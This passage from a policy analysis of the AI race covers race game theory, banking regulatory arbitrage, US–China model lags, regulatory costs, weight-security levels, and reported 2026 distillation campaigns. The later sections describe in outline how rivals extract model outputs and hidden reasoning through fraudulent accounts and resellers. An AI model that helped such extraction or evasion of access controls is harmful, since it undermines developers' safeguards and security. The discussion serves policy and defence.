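These thresholds should not be used as policy targets, since they come from a model that Han and colleagues built because data on the AI race were hard to get. The thresholds depend mostly on three of the model's assumptions.

First, the model measures social welfare by developers' average earnings, so harm to the public does not lower it. If each disaster also cost bystanders 150, three times what a safe developer earns in a round, then at a speed of 1.5 the risk above which safety is better for everyone would fall from 33 percent to 11 percent. The recommendation to encourage risk-taking would also become much harder to defend.

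The speed gained by skipping safety also matters. If skipping it makes a developer only 5 percent faster, regulation helps when the risk is between about 5 percent and 68 percent. Safety rules that slow developers only slightly are therefore worth having at much lower levels of risk than rules that slow them a lot.

The model also assumes that a safe developer competing with an unsafe one gets almost nothing. This is plausible if the first company to reach some milestone can shut out all the others, but much less plausible if the runner-up can sell a similar product a few months later.

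*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and skill can help a team as much as dropping all precautions. If neither knows how capable either team is, the model gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Under the same conditions, five teams raise the chance to 80 percent, while halving the hostility between two teams lowers it to zero. If the two teams stay fully hostile but know each other's capabilities, the chance is 67 percent, because a leader who sees a close rival behind it takes more risks. Rules that make companies publish what their models can do could therefore raise the risk, although publication might also build trust and reduce the hostility.

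In newer models, researchers examine whether fear of a shared catastrophe would make countries stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant work. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which favours a pause.

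In a simplified version of their game, the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Breaking the pause is therefore worse than keeping it if a state would lose more than about 2.3 times as much in a catastrophe as it would gain by winning safely.

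If the rival is already racing, however, the 15 percent risk exists whether or not the other state joins in. Joining gives it half of an 85 percent chance of winning safely, worth 0.425, and pausing gives it nothing. The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same either way, so the size of that harm doesn't affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its whole argument on this cancellation. It finds that making whoever causes a disaster liable for it and sharing the winner's prize would both weaken the incentive to race.

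In the full model, Roussel and colleagues find that racing is hardest to avoid when the two states are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage or if neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. In some conditions, the leader prefers to pause but the state behind it keeps racing, so the fear of moving first is sometimes rational. In others, both states would pause if they trusted each other, so a government that could verify its rival's restraint would have little reason to wait.

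*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. The model is related to a proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026 to slow AI development so that safety work can catch up. In the equilibrium the paper describes, a company that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. If the companies are level, they both pause unless they are too far ahead of safety research, in which case they both race. In this model, waiting can use up the period in which the companies would have been willing to pause.

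### Whether business moves to weaker rules

Governments that are afraid to regulate first often worry about regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. If governments then loosen their own rules to win the business back, this is called a "race to the bottom". AI rules are too new to provide a good test of these fears, but banks have faced different national rules for decades.

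*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) studied bank lending and investment from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. It compared the yearly growth of these flows with surveys of bank regulation, controlling for distance, income, legal institutions and fixed differences between countries. Money tended to move toward weaker supervision. Where supervisors in the banks' home country were one standard deviation more powerful (a typical difference between countries), outflows grew 1.29 percentage points faster a year. Where supervisors in the receiving country were more powerful by the same amount, inflows grew 1.15 points more slowly.

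Those effects are large compared with average growth of 2.89 percent a year, but small compared with the normal variation, a standard deviation of more than 11 points. Weak rules alone were not enough to attract money, and the effects were much stronger when the receiving country was rich and protected property and lenders well. In a separate test of inflows alone, a one standard deviation improvement in creditors' legal rights went with growth that was 6 percent higher. Houston and colleagues tried several methods to rule out that money flows were changing the rules, rather than the reverse, but acknowledge that they could not fully do so.

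Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga (2019), in *Regulatory arbitrage and cross-border syndicated loans*, raise the more basic objection that the earlier data show which country the borrower is in, but not which branch of the bank made the loan. A bank that lends to a company in a lightly regulated country from its strictly regulated head office has not escaped any rules. They therefore looked at where banks had made 149,416 individual loan contributions from 1995 to 2016.

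They did find arbitrage, but it did not last. The share of loans that banks made through subsidiaries in countries with looser capital rules than their own peaked at about 8 percent in 2000 and was below 1 percent after the financial crisis. The yearly estimates suggest that banks avoided strict capital rules from 1999 to 2007, although the effect is statistically significant in only three of those years. There is no sign of it from 2008 to 2014, and from 2008 to 2010 banks showed a statistically significant preference for stricter countries.

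National capital rules had not become more alike, so convergence does not explain the change. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues suggest that either the crisis left lightly regulated branches unable to lend, or regulators began to enforce their rules more firmly on banks' foreign operations. The second explanation would be encouraging for AI, because a country could then limit arbitrage without waiting for others to adopt its rules. But the study cannot separate the two, and after 2006 banks apparently still used foreign subsidiaries to avoid powerful supervisors at home.

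Regulation can shift risk to another country even when companies don't relocate. In *When the cat's away the mice will play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell examined lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks with tighter limits on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad, especially if their home supervisors were less effective. In *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?*, Popov (2012) warns that reducing risk in one market may push it into another.

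Bank takeovers show a similar pattern, but it may be less worrying. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) studied 916 cross-border deals between 1995 and 2012 and found that the buyers' countries tended to have stronger regulation than the targets' countries. In a later article on the research, Karolyi concluded that not all regulatory arbitrage is a cause for concern. A well-supervised bank that buys a badly supervised one may bring better practices.

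The banking evidence only partly supports the idea of a race to the bottom. Some business moved toward weaker rules, but governments did not generally respond by weakening their own. Houston and colleagues report that most countries tightened their restrictions on what banks could do between 1999 and 2006, while a few, including Mexico and Belgium, eased them.

A bank can change which country's rules apply to a loan by making it through a subsidiary, but an AI company that sells its model in the EU has to follow EU rules wherever it is headquartered. Moving therefore gains the company little unless it also gives up the EU market. Arbitrage should be easier for work that never reaches customers, such as training a model or using it inside the company, and a rule limited to products on sale would not cover either.

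## Whether safety rules cost a country its lead

A safety rule can make a country lose its lead even if no company moves abroad, because it may slow AI development at the companies that stay. Abiri collects statements of this view from early 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In a submission to the US government, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could hurt American competitiveness and national security. Google wrote in its own submission that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition, and that policymakers had often ignored the harm misguided regulation does.

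Neither company asked to be free of all rules. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and Google wanted a national framework to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri attributes a more extreme doctrine to this side, in which the national security benefit of every extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight could reduce. That doctrine depends on all three of the premises he attacks: a lasting lead, rules that slow developers substantially, and a net security gain from being first. A moderate opponent need only think that the speed lost to a particular rule matters more than the protection it provides. That judgment depends on how large the lead is and how much the rule would shrink it.

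### How large the lead is

Abiri's main evidence that leads do not last comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024 the American lead also fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a mathematics test. The leads shrank even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI that year and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI.

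These figures are now old, and the percentages are hard to interpret. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the ratings are around 1,300, a lead of 9.3 percent is about 121 points, and the leader should win about 67 percent of comparisons. A lead of 1.7 percent is about 22 points, and the leader should win about 53 percent. If the website had started every model 1,000 points higher, users would have voted the same way, but the two leads would have been 5.3 and 1 percent. Gaps on a fixed test such as MMLU also have to shrink once the best models approach full marks.

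The newest edition of Abiri's source, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) reports that the index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. American private investment in AI had by then reached $285.9 billion a year, according to Caixin Global (2026). By contrast, the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

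Measuring the gap in months is more useful than measuring it in percentages, because a government can compare months with the delay a rule would cause. But the estimate still depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months.

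CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the test results, then looks for American models of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was close in ability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a public test of science questions, it did nearly as well as the newer GPT-5.5, scoring 90 percent against 96. On a private programming test that CAISI had built, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78.

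The private tests are probably more reliable, because a developer cannot tune a model to questions it has never seen. CAISI also committed to its set of tests in advance, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

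The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI reopened the argument in July 2026 with its model Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow China's gap with the U.S. to "weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked Kimi K3 behind only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which were 7 and 37 days older.

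The blogger scaling01 gives those dates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* but answers the title's question with "Not quite". Government testers also found Kimi K3 much weaker at hacking than the best American models, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a different index from Artificial Analysis, designed for comparing models over time, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released.

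That last figure is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which has the most recent measurements. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day when a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
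|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Best open-weight model (Chinese) and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

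### Why an open-weight lag is not a national lag

Raschka's 93 days measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail models that their makers keep to themselves. It doesn't measure how far China trails the United States, even though Kimi is Chinese and the model it trails is American. American companies make the best models overall, yet the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost three months further behind than Kimi. If Anthropic published the weights of its best public model tomorrow, the open-weight lag would fall to zero without changing China's distance behind the United States.

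The lag also depends on which release date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time that Moonshot put the model on sale on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Raschka counts from the release of the weights and gets a lag of 64 days at launch, but counting from the day customers could first use the model gives 52. Some Chinese companies also sell models without publishing the weights, and one of these could be better than Kimi. On Raschka's index, China's best public model was therefore at most 93 days behind on 3 December.

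Private models could change the answer in either direction. Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. For example, a comparison of public models would miss the American lead from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April.

All these measures rely on release dates, so they can also overstate how much a safety rule reduces a country's lead. If a rule made American companies wait a month before each release, the measured American lead would shrink by a month, even if their engineers kept working during the wait.

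### Whether a short lead can last

Abiri lists three reasons supporters of racing expect a lead to last. Few rivals can afford data centers that cost billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips out of China, and customers who have built a model into their software find it costly to switch. He counters that the technology spreads quickly. The price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, researchers take what they know to new employers, and many companies publish their models' weights.

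He is probably right that a rival will soon match any particular American model, but the United States could still keep its lead. If Chinese models trail by seven months year after year, the lead is short but lasting, because American models keep improving too. Epoch AI's figures show roughly this pattern since 2023. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the lead has shrunk, but not that it has disappeared.

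The value of a short lead depends on how fast the technology improves. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country with a three-month lead has models that can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's models can, and a seven-month lead raises that to about 3.4 times. If the doubling took a year, the same leads would mean tasks only about 1.2 and 1.5 times as long. A government that expects progress to accelerate therefore has some reason to care more about each month of its lead.

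Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the lead could grow again if companies with closed models can train them directly on user feedback, which is harder with a model that people download and run elsewhere. The article treats the long-run gap as more a question of economics than of ability, because companies need revenue to pay for the next model. If that is right, sales could affect the lead more than a few weeks of testing would.

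### A delay and a slowdown

Rules can slow down AI in two ways that people often confuse. A one-off delay, such as a month spent setting up a new reporting system, puts a country a month behind where it would have been, and the loss stays at a month. A slower rate of progress puts it further behind every year. A country that develops AI 5 percent more slowly for two years falls 1.2 months behind, which is 5 percent of 24 months.

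The table shows how long a lead would survive a permanent slowdown if the rival's speed did not change.

| Slowdown | Time lost each year | Three-month lead gone after | Seven-month lead gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 months | 25 years | 58 years |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 5 years | 12 years |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 15 months | 35 months |

A 1 percent slowdown would barely affect the race, but a 20 percent slowdown would be serious for a country with a three-month lead. The calculation assumes that the rival gains nothing from the leader. But a rival that learns from the leader's models would probably slow down too, so the lead would last longer than the table implies.

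Safety rules can delay releases without slowing development, or they can slow development too, depending on how legislators write them. Suppose a company releases three models a year and must submit each one to a 30-day government test. If its engineers can work on the next model during the test, each release is 30 days late but development does not slow down. If they have to wait, the company loses 90 days a year, or about a quarter of its development time.

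Staff costs are likely to matter less for the largest developers. Suppose a hypothetical company spends $10 billion a year on research and needs 50 specialists, at $1 million each, to comply with a safety law. The specialists would cost $50 million, or 0.5 percent of the budget. Even if progress were proportional to spending, the company would lose only about two days of progress a year. California's SB 53, a reporting law, should impose mostly this kind of cost. A start-up that spends $20 million a year could not afford the same team, which is a good reason to limit such duties to large developers.

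The absence of a rule can also cause delays. The improvised shutdown of June 2026 kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days, and the delay might have been shorter with a planned test that had a deadline. Anthropic's researchers could presumably keep working during the shutdown, so it delayed customers' access rather than development.

### Evidence from other regulation

The strongest evidence that technology rules can slow companies down comes from the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They mainly compared the market before and after the law, so other changes in the store could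 explain part of the fall.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared young technology companies in the EU with American ones and found that the weekly number of investment deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States. Some investors may have only postponed deals. Others may have moved their money to American companies, which would make the gap larger than the fall in the EU alone.

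Abiri's reply relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Bradford accepts that such rules impose real costs, especially on smaller companies, but blames Europe's technology gap mainly on other factors, including shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. Bradford may well be right about the gap as a whole, but the GDPR could still have made it worse.

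It is unclear how far this evidence applies to frontier AI. The GDPR covers almost any organization that handles Europeans' personal data, including an app developer working alone. A frontier rule covers a handful of very large companies, which are probably less likely to give up because of paperwork. The GDPR studies are a better guide to how the EU's rules for high-risk AI might work out, since those rules apply to many small suppliers.

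Abiri's evidence that regulation helps innovation is weaker than he makes it sound. He cites Cohen and Tubb's meta-analysis of 58 studies as confirmation that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation". In a footnote, however, he says it found that strict but flexible regulation "typically" raises productivity. He also cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that effects on competitiveness are generally small and that regulation can encourage cleaner technologies. By analogy, AI safety rules might lead to better safety technology. That would be valuable, but it would not show that the rules don't harm the development of more capable models.

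Abiri's figures from Britain have a selection problem. In 2015, the Financial Conduct Authority set up a "sandbox" in which companies could test new financial products under supervision. Abiri reports that companies that successfully completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as those outside the sandbox. But the regulator chose which companies to admit, and the figure covers only those that succeeded, so investors might have preferred them anyway. He also cites a study by Cornelli and colleagues that found a 15 percent rise in funding for participants, which is much more believable.

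The sandbox also cut approval time by 40 percent compared with the regulator's usual process. In the United States, the median drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. Both comparisons show that regulators can work faster, but neither includes companies that needed no approval. The drug figures are still encouraging for AI policy, because they suggest that a government can remove much of the delay by giving its regulator enough staff and a fixed deadline.

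Other items in Abiri's list have little to do with the question. He presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence about AI rules, but the 57 percent who wanted regulatory clarity were talking about digital assets. He also lists IBM's report that data standards cut the time it took to clear outside data by 58 percent, but IBM was describing its own program.

He acknowledges that badly designed rules cause harm. By his account, the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks carried a disproportionate share. He reasonably concludes that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one. But this also means evidence about well-designed rules cannot settle an argument about the rules a legislature is likely to pass.

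### What China's approvals show

China is the closest thing to a direct test, because its companies have narrowed the gap under binding rules that took effect in August 2023. Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot, an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT, for roughly six months while they assessed it.

Six months is a long time in this field, but much of that wait was probably due to the approval system being new. Baidu presented the chatbot in March 2023, before the rules were final, and opened it to the public at the end of August, about two weeks after they took effect. By 4 September, eleven companies had reportedly received approval. Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardized.

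By March 2025 companies had registered 346 generative AI services, an average of about 18 a month since the rules began, so the process did not stop releases. The count does not show how long each company waited, how many applications failed or how many companies never applied.

China's progress shows that a country can catch up while requiring approval before release, but Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without that requirement. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, considers China's approach lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. The pre-release assessments also barely cover dangerous capabilities, so they are a poor guide to how long testing for those would take.

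### Whether missing rules lose customers

Some critics think the United States is more likely to lose ground by having too few rules, because foreign customers will not trust its products. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told a conference that American rules were too weak for wide adoption in places like Europe, according to CyberScoop's *Critics warn America’s ‘move fast’ AI strategy could cost it the global market*. If the country does not act, he said, it may have to "play the follower". Senator Mark Kelly argues that strong safeguards could set American AI apart from Chinese and Russian products.

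The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) is less friendly to regulation but reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that the EU regulates too much and has held back innovation, but argues that public trust would help American companies sell their products. It also warns that a serious accident could turn the public against the industry.

The best example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Several countries threatened to ban or restrict it after people used it to generate huge numbers of nonconsensual sexual images of real people. An American law against such tools, enforced on time, could have removed the reason for those threats. But CyberScoop gives no figures for lost sales, by xAI or anyone else, and the threats concerned one company's product, so they do not show that foreign buyers avoid American AI in general.

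The missing American rules may also not matter much to these buyers, because EU rules already give European customers of American companies some protection. For the missing rules to matter, customers would have to distrust American products even when they comply with EU rules. That is possible, particularly after the June shutdown, but they would then be objecting to sudden government action, and a predictable rule would help only if it made such action less likely.

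Buyers weigh price as well as trust. Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Stanford HAI sees competition shifting toward cost, reliability and usefulness now that the best models are so close in ability. Safeguards could make a model more reliable, so the trust argument may become stronger over time. For now, it is a plausible forecast that very few measurements support.

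### Safeguards that last only months

If rivals can match any American model within months, as Abiri argues, then a safeguard on American models also loses much of its value within months. Suppose a law forces American companies to stop their models from helping to design a biological weapon. Once an open-weight model without that protection is equally capable, an attacker can download it. At the lag Raschka measured in December, the open-weight model would catch up in about three months. Abiri accuses his opponents of trading "permanent risks for temporary benefits", but they could answer that he is asking them to give up speed for temporary protection.

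The best reply is that three months can be very useful to defenders. The operators who got early access to Mythos Preview, for example, could repair flaws before similar models were widely available. A repaired flaw stays repaired whoever builds the next model. Each new dangerous capability would give defenders another such period. A rule that slowed development by 5 percent would cause a delay of 0.6 months a year, which is small compared with a three-month head start each time.

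Some safeguards work whether or not a country leads in AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever AI model the customer used. An AI company's internal tests and controls also reduce the chance of an accident with its own systems for as long as the company runs them.

Even if this reply is right, a lead has some value for safety as well as for power, because American safeguards give defenders a head start only while American companies are ahead. Dario Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. Abiri himself accepts that giving up safeguards for a temporary lead might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as the ability to secure critical infrastructure.

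People on both sides therefore have reason to care how much of the lead a rule uses up. If a company finishes a model and lets defenders use it during a 30-day test, the defenders lose nothing. The test may even help them, because rivals cannot learn from the model's answers until they have access to it. A rule that slowed development itself by 20 percent would be much harder to justify on these grounds. It could use up a three-month lead in 15 months, after which American safeguards would no longer give defenders a head start.

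## Theft and copying of AI models, and late chip controls

A country can lose its lead without slowing down if a rival takes what its companies have built. The rival can steal a model's weights, train its own model on the original's answers, or buy the chips it needs to build one as good. Evidence that late rules made any of these easier would most directly support the claim that delay helps adversaries.

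### What stolen weights are worth

When people use a model through the service of the company that made it, the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who runs the weights on other machines avoids these controls. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the company cannot recall the copy.

Running a large model takes hardware, though. Kimi K3 gives an idea of the size of a leading model, although nobody needs to steal it because Moonshot published the weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Information. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 terabytes would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. An intelligence service could easily get that many, and a criminal group could probably rent them.

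The size also gives defenders a chance to notice a theft. Copying 2.8 terabytes takes a little over six hours at one gigabit per second, but 26 days if the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second.

A thief who steals the weights of a model already on sale gains only a short advantage, because open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. A model that its maker has withheld, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, would be worth more to a thief.

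A company's methods may be worth even more, because a rival can use them to build its next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such know-how and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such theft was already a crime, so a new law against it would have added little, though a law on how companies must protect themselves might have done more.

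### The five security levels

Most discussion of such protection uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Each level describes the strongest attacker a company could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
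| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Companies do not publish where they stand on this scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate, and said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. The clearest company statement came in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter security for its best model. This security roughly matches SL3, because Anthropic said it should stop most non-state attackers but excluded state programs that target the company specifically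 and the most sophisticated insiders.

SL5 still looks far off. The first revision of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, the RAND team calls for a national "sprint" to reach SL5, which suggests that companies are not there yet. A determined intelligence service could therefore probably steal a leading American model, though companies may have made secret improvements.

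### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Commission's July 2025 code of practice offers a voluntary way to comply. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state hackers. They can decide which other attackers to expect, so the code does not clearly demand protection against foreign intelligence services. The code exempts any model weaker than one already free to download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

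California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Developers must report a theft of weights as a safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so if a foreign agency quietly copied a company's model, the company would not have to tell the state.

Companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, but it may not be strong enough. Suppose a theft would cost a company $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion, and a security program costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 5 percent. The company would decline the program because its own expected savings would be only $50 million a year, even though the expected savings for society as a whole, including the company, would be $250 million a year.

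A binding security minimum would correct this. It would work even against thieves beyond the law's reach because it would apply to the companies that hold the weights. Lawmakers have had a scale they could write into law since 2024, but none of these laws uses it. This is one of the better cases for the claim that delay creates a security gap. However, strict isolation would make it harder for a company's own researchers to work with their models, which could slow development.

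### How distillation works

A rival can also copy a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher", as the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. In outline, the student's developer does four things.

1. It collects questions that exercise the skill it wants, such as repairing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful, which is why American companies hide or summarise that reasoning.
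3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest.

In the last step, the student sees a question *x* and the first words of the saved answer, and gives a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*wₜ* | *x*, *w*₁, …, *wₜ*₋₁),

where *wₜ* is the teacher's word at position *t*. If the student gave that word a 10 percent chance, the word adds 2.3 to the loss. At 50 percent it adds only 0.7. Over millions of answers, the student comes to write, and to some extent reason, like the teacher.

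Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do it. CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for large-scale extraction through unauthorized access on behalf of a foreign adversary. Both use the same technique, so providers have to tell them apart by who is sending requests and how often.

### The accusations of 2026

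In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once.

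Other American companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack on its Gemini models that used 100,000 queries.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five.

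| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

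The totals cover different periods, so comparing them directly is misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate of about 860,000 exchanges was more than three times as high. The counts also depend on when Anthropic looked. In June it told the Senate that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The later figure may be due to heavier copying, better detection or both.

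The other two companies used middlemen differently. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' prompts and the models' responses.

Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot showed customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. One of those customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, so the footage ended up with an American company.

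The US government supported the accusations on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted.

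Three weeks later OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026) reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that the company had counted 16,000 such requests from 4,000 accounts. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot.

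China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). It also said that distillation is common worldwide, including among American companies. The ministry had made both arguments before, in response to accusations about Kimi K3, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* shows. Distillation in general is common, but that doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts and stolen credit cards.

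Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The government's advisory makes it unlikely that the whole story is wrong, but the exact volumes are less certain.

### How much copying helps a rival

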